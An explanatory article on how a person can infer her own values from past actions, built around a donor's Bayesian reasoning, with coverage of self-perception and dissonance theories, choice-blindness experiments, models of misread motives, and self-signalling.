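# Learning one's own values from one's past actions

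## Being unsure of one's own values

A person or machine that learns its values from its past actions treats those actions as evidence about what it ultimately cares about, for instance how much weight it gives to other people's welfare. Psychologists have studied this inference in people since the 1960s, and economists have modelled it since the 1970s. Philosophers argue over whether a person can properly come to know her own mind this way, and engineers have run into some of the same difficulties when building artificial agents that must work out what to pursue.

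Suppose a charity asks Ana for money. She reads the appeal and feels some sympathy for the people in it, but she wonders whether the feeling reflects her values. She may be altruistic and care a good deal about the welfare of strangers, or she may be selfish and in a kind mood because she slept well. Examining the feeling more closely does not help much, because a kind mood and a kind character can feel the same.

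Her doubt is ordinary. In *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of the economic research, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) say people are often conflicted about how much they would really sacrifice for a group's cause, or how much their work matters to them compared with their family. They add that the people least secure in an identity, such as adolescents and recent converts, are often the most zealous in affirming it.

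Ana is unsure of a fixed fact about herself, which economists call her *type*. Her type is either altruistic or selfish, a crude division because most people fall somewhere in between. Bénabou and Henkel instead represent the type as a number, which can stand for generosity, ability or attachment to a religion, and define a person's *self-image* as her beliefs about that number. The sympathy is a *noisy signal* of Ana's type, meaning that it is right more often than not but can mislead. *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise* (2023), a paper on the design of collective decisions, uses a simple version of this set-up. Each person has one of two equally likely types but sees only a signal of it, which is more likely than not to be correct. People in such a model can misreport their preferences without meaning to deceive anyone, because they are mistaken about them.

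### What a pang of sympathy is worth

Say that Ana starts out evenly divided. Her *prior*, the probability she gives to being altruistic before taking in the evidence, is 0.5. From what she knows of people, she reckons that an altruistic person feels sympathy at 80% of such appeals and a selfish person, in the right mood, at 40%. The probability she should hold after noticing her sympathy is her *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, that is, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

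$$\frac{P(\text{altruistic}\mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{selfish}\mid \text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{altruistic})}{P(\text{selfish})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{altruistic})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{selfish})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as a measure of how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does. Ana's prior odds are 1 to 1 and her likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, so her posterior odds of being altruistic are 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. If she had felt nothing, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.6 and her posterior odds 1 to 3, a probability of one quarter.

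If a second appeal moves Ana next month, she can multiply by 2 again and reach odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. This assumes that the two feelings are independent given whether she is altruistic or selfish. If both appeals instead arrive on the same cheerful afternoon, her mood may explain both feelings, and the second adds little evidence. The result also depends on the two percentages, which Ana has to estimate. If selfish people feel moved as often as altruistic people but act on it less, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing about her type from feeling moved.

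Ana can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. If she is selfish, there is a 40% chance that she will feel sympathy anyway and conclude that she is probably altruistic. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* gives a simpler example. Alice assigns a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that a die is loaded so that five comes up one throw in five. If the die is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that it shows another number, which would lower her probability that it is loaded to about 0.096. A five would raise it to about 0.118. Over many such first throws of a loaded die, her posterior averages just above 0.1, so she moves toward the truth on average even though most throws move her away from it. Similarly, if Ana is selfish, the probability she assigns to being selfish rises on average from 0.5 to about 0.58 after the appeal.

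Ana cannot do that last sum for her own case, of course, because she does not know which type she is. What she can work out before opening the envelope is how likely each feeling is by her own lights. Sympathy has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for feeling nothing. Now weight the two posteriors by those chances:

$$0.6\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.4\times\tfrac{1}{4}=0.5$$

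She expects to end, on average, exactly where she began. The numbers are not special. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the general identity, under the name "Mixing", among the immediate consequences of the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

A correct reasoner's expected posterior equals her prior, and so Ana cannot plan to shift her own beliefs in a chosen direction on average.

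Ana can often predict which way her beliefs will move without breaking this rule, though people sometimes overstate it as forbidding that. If she were already 95% sure of being altruistic, she would have a 78% chance of feeling sympathy, which would raise her confidence to about 97%. Feeling nothing would lower it to about 86%. The rise is smaller but more likely than the fall, so her expected confidence stays at 95%. She can also choose how much her beliefs might change. A searching test of character could raise or lower her confidence a lot, while throwing the envelope away unopened would leave it unchanged, but she can't change the average she should expect.

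Bernhard Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* applies the point to someone who would like to believe that she is popular, whether or not she is. Salow argues that nobody can intentionally slant an inquiry toward the answer they want. For example, Ana might ask only her fondest friends whether she is generous. But she knows that they would say yes whether or not she is, so their answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change her belief. The argument seems to require that the inquirer be clear about what her evidence is, and Salow uses the impossibility of intentionally slanted inquiry to support a disputed principle about people's access to their own evidence.

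Real people get around the rule in other ways. Bénabou and Henkel survey work on selective memory and on people who respond more readily to good news about themselves than to bad. If Ana remembers her gifts and forgets her refusals, her opinion of herself will steadily rise. But she would be breaking Bayes' rule, and would have to stop if she noticed.

### Moral doubt and changes of heart

Being unsure what one values is different from being unsure what is right, though the two are easy to confuse. Ana might know that strangers matter very little to her and still wonder whether she ought to give. Her record of donations cannot settle that question. A lifetime of refusals would be good evidence that she does not care about the poor, but it would not show whether she should care. She could also be certain that giving is right and have no idea whether she cares about the people it helps.

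Being uncertain about one's values is also different from having values that change. If Ana was selfish at twenty and altruistic at forty, and knew it both times, she was never unsure of her values, but her actions at twenty are poor evidence of what she values now. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about one's own values from uncertainty about the state of the world. It also separates its subject from the problem of "transformative" experiences, which change a person's preferences.

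These conditions can be hard for an onlooker to tell apart. If Ana gives ten dollars this year and fifty the next, she may have come to care more, accepted a duty she used to doubt, or concluded that she cared all along. Bénabou and Henkel grant that preferences change over time, but their framework holds the person's type fixed, so only her beliefs about herself change. They contrast this with earlier economic work by George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, which models identity as the norms and payoffs attached to membership of a group. They write that, in simplified terms, agents choose their preferences in the older models and their beliefs in the newer ones.

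Holding the type fixed is useful because Ana's self-image can then be right or wrong. But it leaves out the possibility that giving makes a person more generous, which matters once early actions shape later ones.

Learning one's values this way also assumes that there is already a fact about what they are. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, who wrote some of the earliest Bayesian models of this kind in the 1970s, treated a person's values as an unknown quantity to estimate. London and Mohseni are more interested in values that nobody has spelled out yet. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until each thinks harder about what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they have no reason to quarrel. Ana's wish to "help people" may be just as imprecise. She may never have asked herself whether a neighbour counts for more than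 a stranger abroad, and her past gifts may not contain an answer.

London and Mohseni also cite a distinction that John Dewey and James Tufts drew in 1936, between people who need strength of will because they fail to act on their own judgment and people who need reflection because they are unsure how to reconcile competing values. Ana's record is harder to interpret as a result, because a refusal is also a noisy signal. If she puts the appeal aside and never pays, she may be selfish, or she may care but be bad at following through.

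### Smith, Festinger and Bem

The idea of a self that watches itself goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *The Impartial Spectator*, an excerpt from his *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith imagines a human being who grows up entirely alone. Such a person could no more think about his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he has no mirror. In society, other people's approval and disapproval serve as his mirror, and he later learns to play their part himself. "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons", Smith writes, a spectator who judges and an agent whose conduct is judged. In the 1761 edition, Smith called the agent "the pannel", the Scottish term for the accused in a trial, and insisted that spectator and agent could not be the same in every respect.

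Smith's courtroom language shows that his problem is still far from Ana's. His spectator judges whether conduct deserves approval, which is a question about right and wrong, by entering into the agent's motives as if they were open to view. Ana's difficulty is that she can't see her own motives that way.

According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done, and they reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. If Ana thinks of herself as generous but has just refused the charity, she might decide that it wastes its money. Bénabou and Henkel note that people typically resolve such conflicts in favour of their existing self-image, so the discomfort can prevent learning as easily as cause it.

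In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he set out most fully in 1972, people lack direct access to many of their own attitudes and infer them from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would. This explanation doesn't rely on discomfort. Ana sees that she gave and that nobody pressed her, so she concludes that she must care. She would conclude much less if the collector had been her boss. A selfish Ana would probably have given then too, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule would be close to 1 and her giving would be weak evidence that she cares.

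In a 1970 formulation that Greenwald (1975) reproduces, Bem and a colleague said that people infer their attitudes from their conduct when their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". Psychologists tried to use that condition to test Bem's self-perception theory against Festinger's dissonance theory. If an experimenter reminds people of their original attitude before they explain their conduct, dissonance theory predicts a larger change of attitude, because the clash between the two should be more obvious. Self-perception theory predicts a smaller change, because people who are clearly aware of their attitude don't need to infer it. Greenwald argued that experiments of this sort could not decide between the two theories.

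A later experiment suggests that both are right about different cases. In *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977), participants committed to endorsing a position, and some of them could attribute any unease to something external. When the position was one they would normally reject, those participants changed their attitudes no more than people who had little choice about endorsing it. When the position was within the range they already found acceptable, their attitudes changed anyway. Discomfort seems to drive the change when people act against their convictions, but it seems unnecessary when they act only a little beyond them. A modest gift to a charity that Ana mildly approves of is one of the milder cases, which suit Bem's theory.

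The economists who took up Bem's idea added that people care what their values turn out to be. In *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, Tirole and Bénabou describe people who are sometimes unsure of their "deep values" and infer them from past choices. Ana may simply enjoy thinking well of herself, but doing so might also keep her at a hard task she would otherwise drop, or help her convince others of her good qualities.

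That motive makes Ana an unusual observer of herself. Her sympathy came unasked, but she chooses whether to make the gift, knowing that she will later look back on it as evidence. She may give partly for what she will learn about herself by giving, which economists call *self-signalling*. A selfish Ana who wanted to think well of herself could give for the same reason. Her case raises the questions of what past actions can teach an agent about its values, and what goes wrong when the learner also chooses the actions.

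## Inferring values from past actions

Suppose for now that Ana has no wish to think well of herself and only wants an accurate answer. A year after the appeal, she finds a receipt showing that she gave. If altruistic people give to 80% of such appeals and selfish people to 40%, her gift has a likelihood ratio of 2. It raises her probability that she is altruistic from 0.5 to 0.67, as her sympathy did.

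If she finds receipts for three gifts, and her decisions were independent of one another given her type, she can multiply by 2 three times:

$$\frac{P(\text{altruistic}\mid\text{three gifts})}{P(\text{selfish}\mid\text{three gifts})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^3=8$$

Odds of 8 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.89. She could still be wrong, since about one selfish person in sixteen would have given all three times. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third, so it should change her estimate more than a gift does. One gift and one refusal would leave her with a probability of 0.4.

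But if the three receipts come from a standing order she set up once, they record a single decision, and the right answer is still 0.67.

### Pressure and excuses

Suppose that people who would otherwise have refused give nine times in ten when Ana's boss is collecting. Altruistic people now give 98% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) and selfish people 94% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9). The likelihood ratio of a gift falls from 2 to about 1.04, and Ana's posterior is only 0.51. But if she refused her boss, she should learn as much as from any other refusal, because the likelihood ratio is still one third (2% to 6%).

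An excuse has the opposite effect. Suppose Ana's bank account is empty half the time, whether she is altruistic or selfish, and she can't tell from her records which months those were. Altruistic people in her position give to 40% of appeals and selfish people to 20%, so a gift still has a ratio of 2. A refusal now has a ratio of 0.6/0.8, which lowers her probability of being altruistic from 0.5 to 0.43 instead of to 0.25. If she knows the account was empty that month, she learns nothing from having refused.

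So Ana needs to remember the circumstances as well as the act, and people often fail to allow for circumstances. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, cite an experiment in which people who were thirsty when they first tried a new drink wanted it more later. They also cite evidence that people who visited an amusement park in good weather were more likely to go back. Both groups seem to have mistaken a passing condition for a lasting taste. They were judging from how they had felt, but Ana could make the same mistake when judging from what she did.

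### Forgetting why

The percentages for giving are the same as the ones Ana used earlier for feeling sympathy. The simplest explanation is that she gives whenever she feels sympathy and refuses whenever she doesn't. On the day of the appeal, then, she feels sympathy, raises her probability of being altruistic to 0.67, and gives. It would be a mistake to raise it again because she gave. Once she feels sympathy she will give whichever type she is:

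$$P(\text{gift}\mid\text{sympathy, altruistic})=P(\text{gift}\mid\text{sympathy, selfish})=1$$

The gift has a likelihood ratio of 1 for someone who already knows about the sympathy. If Ana counted both as evidence, she would count the same feeling twice and reach 0.8. In general, an agent that still remembers the signal it acted on learns nothing about its type from the action, if its type affected the action only through that signal.

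A year later Ana has forgotten what she felt, and the receipt becomes useful. She can reason that she must have felt sympathy, since she gave, and so get back to 0.67. She remembers what she did but not why, which is a case of *information loss*. Her past actions are informative only because of that loss, and she can't learn more from them than she knew at the time.

The proviso about the signal matters because people may act on motives they never notice. Suppose that when they feel the same pang of sympathy, altruistic people give nine times in ten and selfish people give six times in ten. Ana should then learn something about her type even as she writes the cheque, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of altruism, because her type affected the gift by a route she couldn't observe. This is closer to the situation Bem had in mind. Heidhues and colleagues show that agents behave in much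 the same way whether they forget their reasons or never had access to them.

Forgetting can even be sensible. Heidhues and colleagues point out that an agent that believes it can infer its motives from its actions has no reason to remember those motives if remembering takes any effort. They also prove that an agent with an accurate view of its motives eventually learns the truth this way, as if it had remembered everything. Their proof requires that different signals lead to different actions. Ana's yes or no doesn't meet that condition, because she might give out of a faint pang or overwhelming pity, so she would learn more from the amount she gave.

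### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Ana concludes after her first gift that she is probably generous. She then gives to two more appeals because a generous person would, without noticing whether they move her. If she counts each of the three gifts at a likelihood ratio of 2, her probability that she is generous will be 0.89. But she would have made the two later gifts whether or not she was generous, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and her probability should still be 0.67.

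Ana is double counting, because her self-image led to the gifts and she then uses the gifts as new evidence for the self-image. The error grows with every repetition. If only the first of twenty gifts reflected a feeling, she would give herself odds of more than a million to one when the right odds were still 2 to 1.

To avoid the error, she has to interpret each action in light of what she believed about herself when she took it. The agent in Heidhues and colleagues' model does this automatically. It remembers its whole series of actions, reconstructs the belief it held at each point, and infers what signal, given that belief, would have led it to act that way. Ana would need an unusually good memory, or a diary, to do the same.

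Her self-image could also affect her record more directly, by filling the gaps in it. In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues had 100 people play a 60-round game in which they chose one of three boxes to look for gems. One of the three positions never held gems, and players gradually learned to avoid it. They then saw the same boxes again and tried to repeat their original choices, which they managed 66% of the time. When players misremembered a choice that had won them gems, random guessing between the two wrong boxes would have led them to pick the one in the empty position half the time. They picked it only 40% of the time, and 38% in a second version of the game.

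Players seem to have filled the gaps in their memory with what they thought they would have done, given what they had since learned about the game, even though they had made the decisions only minutes earlier. If Ana can't remember whether she gave last March, and assumes she did because she thinks of herself as generous, she will later remember a gift that supports her opinion of herself. The experiment involved guesses about boxes, not moral choices, so it shows how such an error could arise but not how common it is when people judge their own character.

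### Defending choices one did not make

Researchers can also falsify the record of a person's choice and see how the person explains it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

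Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once and no more than 26% in total, including those they mentioned only in interviews afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Most explained the choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, while others described the face they had picked, so they had kept at least part of their original reasons. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

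The explanations fit the idea that people work out their reasons from what they appear to have done. But people might also say something plausible just because an experimenter asked, without changing their minds. Their later choices are a better test. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe a follow-up in which people saw the same pairs again. They chose the same face as before in 93% of ordinary pairs, but in only 56% of the pairs where the experimenter had swapped the photographs. They also tended to rate the face they wrongly thought they had chosen above the one they had really chosen.

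This reasoning can be sound. If someone has lost track of her reasons and is looking at a photograph she seems to have picked seconds ago, she has good evidence that she preferred it. Johansson and colleagues remarked in the original study that a person who reaches for a bottle of beer seldom ends up holding a glass of milk. It is more surprising how quickly people lose track of their reasons, or how few they had to begin with.

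Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions, since choosing the prettier of two strangers matters little. They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). When participants turned back to discuss their answers, a hidden strip of paper had come off the page and reversed the wording of two statements. A person who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want to permit it. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once.

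People noticed reversals more often when they had given a strong opinion, but they still missed about a third of them when their answer had been at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions in general as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else. If Ana feels sure her convictions are firm, that feeling may be a poor guide to whether she would notice someone changing them.

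Voting intentions can also shift when people are given a false record of their own political views. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, had voters fill in a questionnaire on twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly prepared a set of answers favouring the other side and stuck it over the real one. These voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% endorsed a total score that put them in the opposite camp. Their stated voting intentions then moved by an average of 15.9 points out of 100 toward the false score, while those of a control group of 47 moved by 1.7. About half of the people whose intentions didn't move cited their ideology or how they had voted before, so in Bayesian terms their long record outweighed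 one questionnaire.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same thing before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and got a different result. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people missed 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who initially supported a candidate changed their voting intention. In an online version with 3,106 people, participants missed 55% of the alterations, and 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those whose answers were not altered, a difference that could easily be chance. People can apparently accept false evidence about several of their opinions without changing the larger commitment those opinions are supposed to express.

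The online participants were also less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they did not ask to correct the altered ones. They seem to have lost only some of the information about their original view, although they could not say that anything was wrong.

The effects can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a tablet that moved people's answers to the other side of the scale. One group only confirmed the answers aloud, and another also explained them. People corrected about half of the changes. A week later, attitudes were still shifted toward the false answers, considerably more so among those who had explained them. The study had 140 participants, and a replication with 232 found the same pattern. However, the paper cites an earlier experiment with faces in which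 the effect had disappeared after a week.

The difference between the groups is hard to explain as inference from past actions alone. Both saw the same kind of false record, so both should have moved by the same amount. Perhaps the people who gave explanations double counted the false answers, by treating arguments they had made only because of those answers as further evidence of what they believed. Or perhaps they thought of good arguments they had never considered, and persuaded themselves.

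*Depolarizing American voters*, a 2020 study, found that false feedback about their survey answers made people see themselves, at least for a while, as more open to rival candidates. It explains the change as self-inference, in which participants looked at their answers and inferred their reasons from them. All these experiments altered a record of tastes or opinions that people had expressed without giving anything up. Ana gave away money, so she might remember her reasons better than the participants remembered theirs.

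### A false picture of one's own motives

So far Ana has known how altruistic and selfish people behave, and has only been unsure which she is. Heidhues and colleagues study an agent that confidently underestimates a motive it would rather not have. It remembers its actions but not the passing signals, or shocks, that prompted them. Because it never questions its view of its motives, it revises its beliefs about something else when its behaviour surprises it.

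One version of their model concerns a person who divides resources between two groups and has an unacknowledged prejudice against one of them. The equations also suit Ana if an unacknowledged selfishness takes the place of the prejudice. Let $\Theta$ be the amount that the average appeal deserves, in dollars, which Ana doesn't know. Each appeal gives her an impression of how deserving it is:

$$s_t=\Theta+\varepsilon_t$$

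where $\varepsilon_t$ is random and averages zero. The best estimate of what a particular appeal deserves combines the average with the impression:

$$\phi_t=l\,\Theta+(1-l)\,s_t$$

The number $l$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the average, and it is larger when impressions are less reliable. Since Ana doesn't know $\Theta$, she uses her belief about it, $\tilde\theta$. If she gives an amount $a$, her true utility $v$ and the utility she believes she has, $\tilde v$, are

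$$v=(\phi_t-b)\,a-\frac{a^2}{2},\qquad \tilde v=\phi_t\,a-\frac{a^2}{2}$$

$b$ measures the selfishness she doesn't admit to. If she maximised $\tilde v$, she would give exactly what the appeal deserves, $a=\phi_t$. She actually maximises $v$, so she gives $b$ dollars less.

Her beliefs settle down when the gifts she expects to make match the ones she makes. The left side below is what she actually gives, and the right side is what she expects to give if her belief about the average is correct:

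$$l\tilde\theta+(1-l)(\Theta+\varepsilon_t)-b\;=\;l\tilde\theta+(1-l)(\tilde\theta+\varepsilon_t)$$

Solving for her belief gives

$$\tilde\theta=\Theta-\frac{b}{1-l}$$

Heidhues and colleagues call a stable belief of this kind a *self-observation equilibrium*, and prove that the agent's beliefs converge to it.

Suppose the average appeal deserves $100, Ana's hidden selfishness lowers each gift by $20, and she puts equal weight on the average and on her impression of the appeal, so that $l=0.5$. She starts out fairly confident that the average is $100, which is correct. She gives $80 to an average appeal. Later she remembers the $80 but not her impression. She assumes she gave what the appeal deserved, so she concludes it must have struck her as worth about $60, since half of 100 plus half of 60 is 80. As she collects more such memories, her opinion of charities falls, and so do her gifts.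 When she believes the average is $80, she gives $70. She stops revising when she believes the average is $60, because she then gives $60 to an average appeal.

The table compares her with two other versions of herself. The last column shows how far the gift to an average appeal falls short of the best possible result, judged by $\tilde v$, the values she thinks she has.

| | Believes the average appeal deserves | Gives on average | Loss by the values she thinks she has |
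|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden selfishness | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| Selfish and aware of it | $100 | $80 | 200 |
| Selfish and unaware of it | $60 | $60 | 800 |

The unaware Ana does worse by her own standards than she would if she knew she was selfish. She gives even less than the $80 she would selfishly prefer to give if she had an accurate view of charities. She does even worse when her impressions are vague. If $l$ were 0.75, she would come to believe that the average appeal deserved $20, and would give only $20.

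Heidhues and colleagues prove that a false self-view always does this kind of harm when the lasting fact and the passing signal push the action in the same direction. In Ana's case, both a higher average and a better impression lead her to give more. The result can fail when they push in opposite directions. Their example is a procrastinator who thinks he is patient. He notices how often he delays and concludes he is usually very busy. On an ordinary day he then believes he has more time than usual, so he gets on with the work. In one version of the model, this error exactly cancels his tendency to delay.

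#### Predicting oneself well

The unaware Ana correctly expects to give about $60 to the average appeal, even though she is wrong about both her motives and the charities. Accurate predictions like hers, which economists often treat as a sign of self-knowledge, are therefore possible without it. Her errors show when circumstances change. If she moves to a new town with unfamiliar charities, she will again expect to be generous, give less than she expected, and gradually decide that these charities are undeserving too.

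Heidhues and colleagues argue that something similar happens to people with *present bias*, who give the future less weight than they would like to. Suppose a student weighs the later costs of going to parties by a factor $\beta$, but believes that he uses a higher factor $\tilde\beta$. If each unit of partying has a future cost $\kappa$, and $\Theta$ is now how much he enjoys it on average, his belief settles at

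$$\tilde\theta=\Theta+\frac{\tilde\beta-\beta}{1-l}\,\kappa$$

He goes out more than he expected to, concludes that he must love parties, and so goes out even more. His false belief grows with the later cost $\kappa$, although $\kappa$ does not affect how much he enjoys a party.

Some of the evidence comes from a 2022 study of payday loans by Hunt Allcott and colleagues. Among inexperienced borrowers, they estimated a true present-bias factor of 0.73 and a believed factor of 0.92, where 1 means no present bias. Among experienced borrowers, both estimates were 0.86. If the borrowers had simply learned how present-biased they were, the believed factor should have fallen to 0.73. Instead it fell by 0.06, and the estimate of the true factor rose by 0.13. Heidhues and colleagues' model predicts a rise in the estimated true factor, because a researcher who assumes that borrowers know their own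 needs will mistake an experienced borrower's false beliefs for patience.

Another explanation, from Allcott and colleagues, is that the borrowers understood their present bias all along and learned how hard it was to repay. But even experienced borrowers overestimated how much they would respond to a reward for borrowing less, which fits the idea that they still thought they were more patient than they were.

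#### Why the error lasts

Ana makes this mistake only if she has both a false self-view and information loss. If she remembered her impressions, she could average them to learn what charities deserve, even if she was wrong about her motives. If she understood her motives, she could correctly infer her forgotten impressions from her gifts. Because she has forgotten her impressions, she has a reason to consult her past actions but nothing to check her interpretation against.

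The model's strongest assumption is that Ana never doubts her motives. Heidhues and colleagues defend it by pointing out that most adults have had plenty of chances to learn about themselves, so any flattering errors they still have must be stubborn. But even if Ana did doubt her motives, she would find it hard to discover the truth from her donations in one place. Once she has settled into giving $60, her record fits a generous person facing bad charities exactly as well as it fits a selfish person who has misjudged good ones. She would learn more by comparing places. If charities seem to disappoint her everywhere, her own selfishness becomes the more likely explanation.

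If someone convinced her of it, she would improve without becoming less selfish. She could reinterpret her old gifts, recover an accurate opinion of charities, and go back to giving $80.

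## Choosing an action for what it will show

Suppose Ana hopes to find that she is altruistic. The charity has written again, and she knows she will later treat her response as evidence. A gift would help the people in the appeal, and it would also be good news about her. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, define a self-signalling action as one a person takes to get good news about her disposition or prospects, even when the action can't affect either. Their model goes back to Ronit Bodner's 1995 dissertation, which was also about donating to charity.

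### Two kinds of utility

*Outcome utility* is the satisfaction that a result would give Ana if she had no choice about it. A tax that goes to the poor pleases a generous taxpayer more than a selfish one, but neither learns anything about herself by paying it. *Diagnostic utility* is the pleasure or pain of what a free choice reveals. Write $\theta$ for Ana's actual type, $\theta'$ for each type she thinks she might be, and $p(\theta')$ for her self-image before she chooses. $V(\theta')$ is how good she would feel if an infallible test told her that she was of type $\theta'$. If she chooses $x$, her self-image changes to $p(\theta'\mid x)$, and her total utility is

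$$U(x,\theta)=\underbrace{u(x,\theta)}_{\text{outcome}}+\underbrace{\lambda\sum_{\theta'}V(\theta')\,\big[p(\theta'\mid x)-p(\theta')\big]}_{\text{diagnostic}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is zero for someone who doesn't care what her choices reveal.

The formula includes Ana's actual type even though she doesn't know what it is. Prelec and Bodner explain this by saying that "the gut" knows. Her altruism or selfishness influences her when she chooses, but she can't discover it beforehand by imagining what she would do. The model depends on this assumption, because if Ana could look up her type, she would have nothing to learn from giving.

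Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is altruistic, and finding out that she is altruistic rather than selfish is worth $30 to her. If the probability is $\pi$ after her choice, the choice has a diagnostic utility of $30(\pi-0.5)$ dollars, which ranges from −$15 to $15. She can give nothing, $10 or $35. The table shows the outcome utility of each gift compared with giving nothing.

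| | Gift of $10 | Gift of $35 |
|---|---|---|
| If Ana is altruistic | +$5 | −$5 |
| If Ana is selfish | −$10 | −$35 |

If she cared only about outcomes, she would give $10 if she was altruistic and nothing if she was selfish.

### Face value and discounting

What Ana learns from a gift depends on whether she knows she wanted the good news. If she doesn't, she interprets the gift as if she cared only about outcomes. Under that interpretation, only an altruistic person gives $10, so giving makes her certain she is altruistic and refusing makes her certain she is selfish. A selfish Ana then gets −10 + 15 = $5 from giving and −$15 from refusing, so she gives and wrongly concludes that she is altruistic.

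Prelec and Bodner suspect that most people are close to this, since people tend to think too highly of themselves. In their explanation, Ana is unaware of one of her motives, so without lying she gives herself full credit for a gift she made partly to get that credit.

If Ana does know about the motive, she has to allow for it when she interprets the gift. Both types would now give $10, so she learns nothing from the gift and her probability stays at 0.5. A selfish Ana would still give, because losing $10 is better than getting the bad news from a refusal, which is worth −$15 to her.

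An altruistic Ana can do better by giving $35. A selfish Ana would not give that much, because even complete certainty that she was altruistic would leave her at −35 + 15 = −$20, whereas giving $10 leaves her at −$10. The $35 gift is therefore convincing evidence of altruism. It gives an altruistic Ana −5 + 15 = $10, compared with the $5 she gets from a $10 gift that proves nothing. But once altruistic people give $35, a $10 gift marks the giver as selfish, so a selfish Ana may as well keep her money. Discounting has raised the gift Ana needs to make for a good opinion of herself from $10 to $35.

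Prelec and Bodner describe the same escalation in general terms. Inferior types imitate good conduct, so superior types have to behave even better to distinguish themselves. This pushes people toward perfect conduct and toward rules that say "always" or "never". If the charity accepted only $10, Ana could not go higher. Everyone would give, so nobody would learn anything from giving, but they would all keep giving for fear of what a refusal would show. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, where failing to wash proves that the hands are dirty even though washing doesn't prove that they are clean. Which of these patterns Ana falls into depends on what she would infer from gifts that nobody expects, and a full equilibrium model has to specify this.

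A high standard affects Ana differently depending on why she cares. If she wants to have a good heart, the standard discourages her, because once she expects herself to give nearly every time, another gift is weak evidence of deep generosity and a single refusal is strong evidence against it. If she only wants to be someone who gives, the same standard reassures her, because she can expect to give next time even after a lapse.

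Promises are a cheaper way to get good news about one's own values. If Ana pledges $35 to a fund that has a one-in-ten chance of collecting it, the pledge costs her $3.50 on average. In Bodner's experiments with pledges of this kind, people who thought they weren't altruistic enough were relatively more generous when they were unlikely to have to pay.

### The cold-water experiment

In most real decisions, it is hard to separate what an action shows about a person from what it achieves. A donor learns about herself, but she also helps someone. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied a case where the action could only supply evidence. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold circulating water for as long as they could. The students then heard that people have either a healthy type of heart, linked to a long life, or an unhealthy type,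 linked to a short one. Half of them heard that people with the healthy type tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard the reverse. The students then exercised and put their arms back in the water.

All of this was invented, but even students who believed it had no reason to think the water could change the hearts they were born with. Most still held out longer when they were told that endurance was a sign of a healthy heart, and gave up sooner when they were told it was a sign of an unhealthy one.

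Afterwards the experimenters asked participants whether they had done this on purpose. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 29 of the 38 denied it and nine admitted it. About 60% of those who denied it believed that they had the healthy heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. One would expect this if the deniers treated their result as evidence about their health and the others discounted it. But 20% of nine is about two people, and with groups this small, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The Stanford University News Service reported that Tversky, speaking at a colloquium, called the denial "an essential step" toward inferring that one is in better health.

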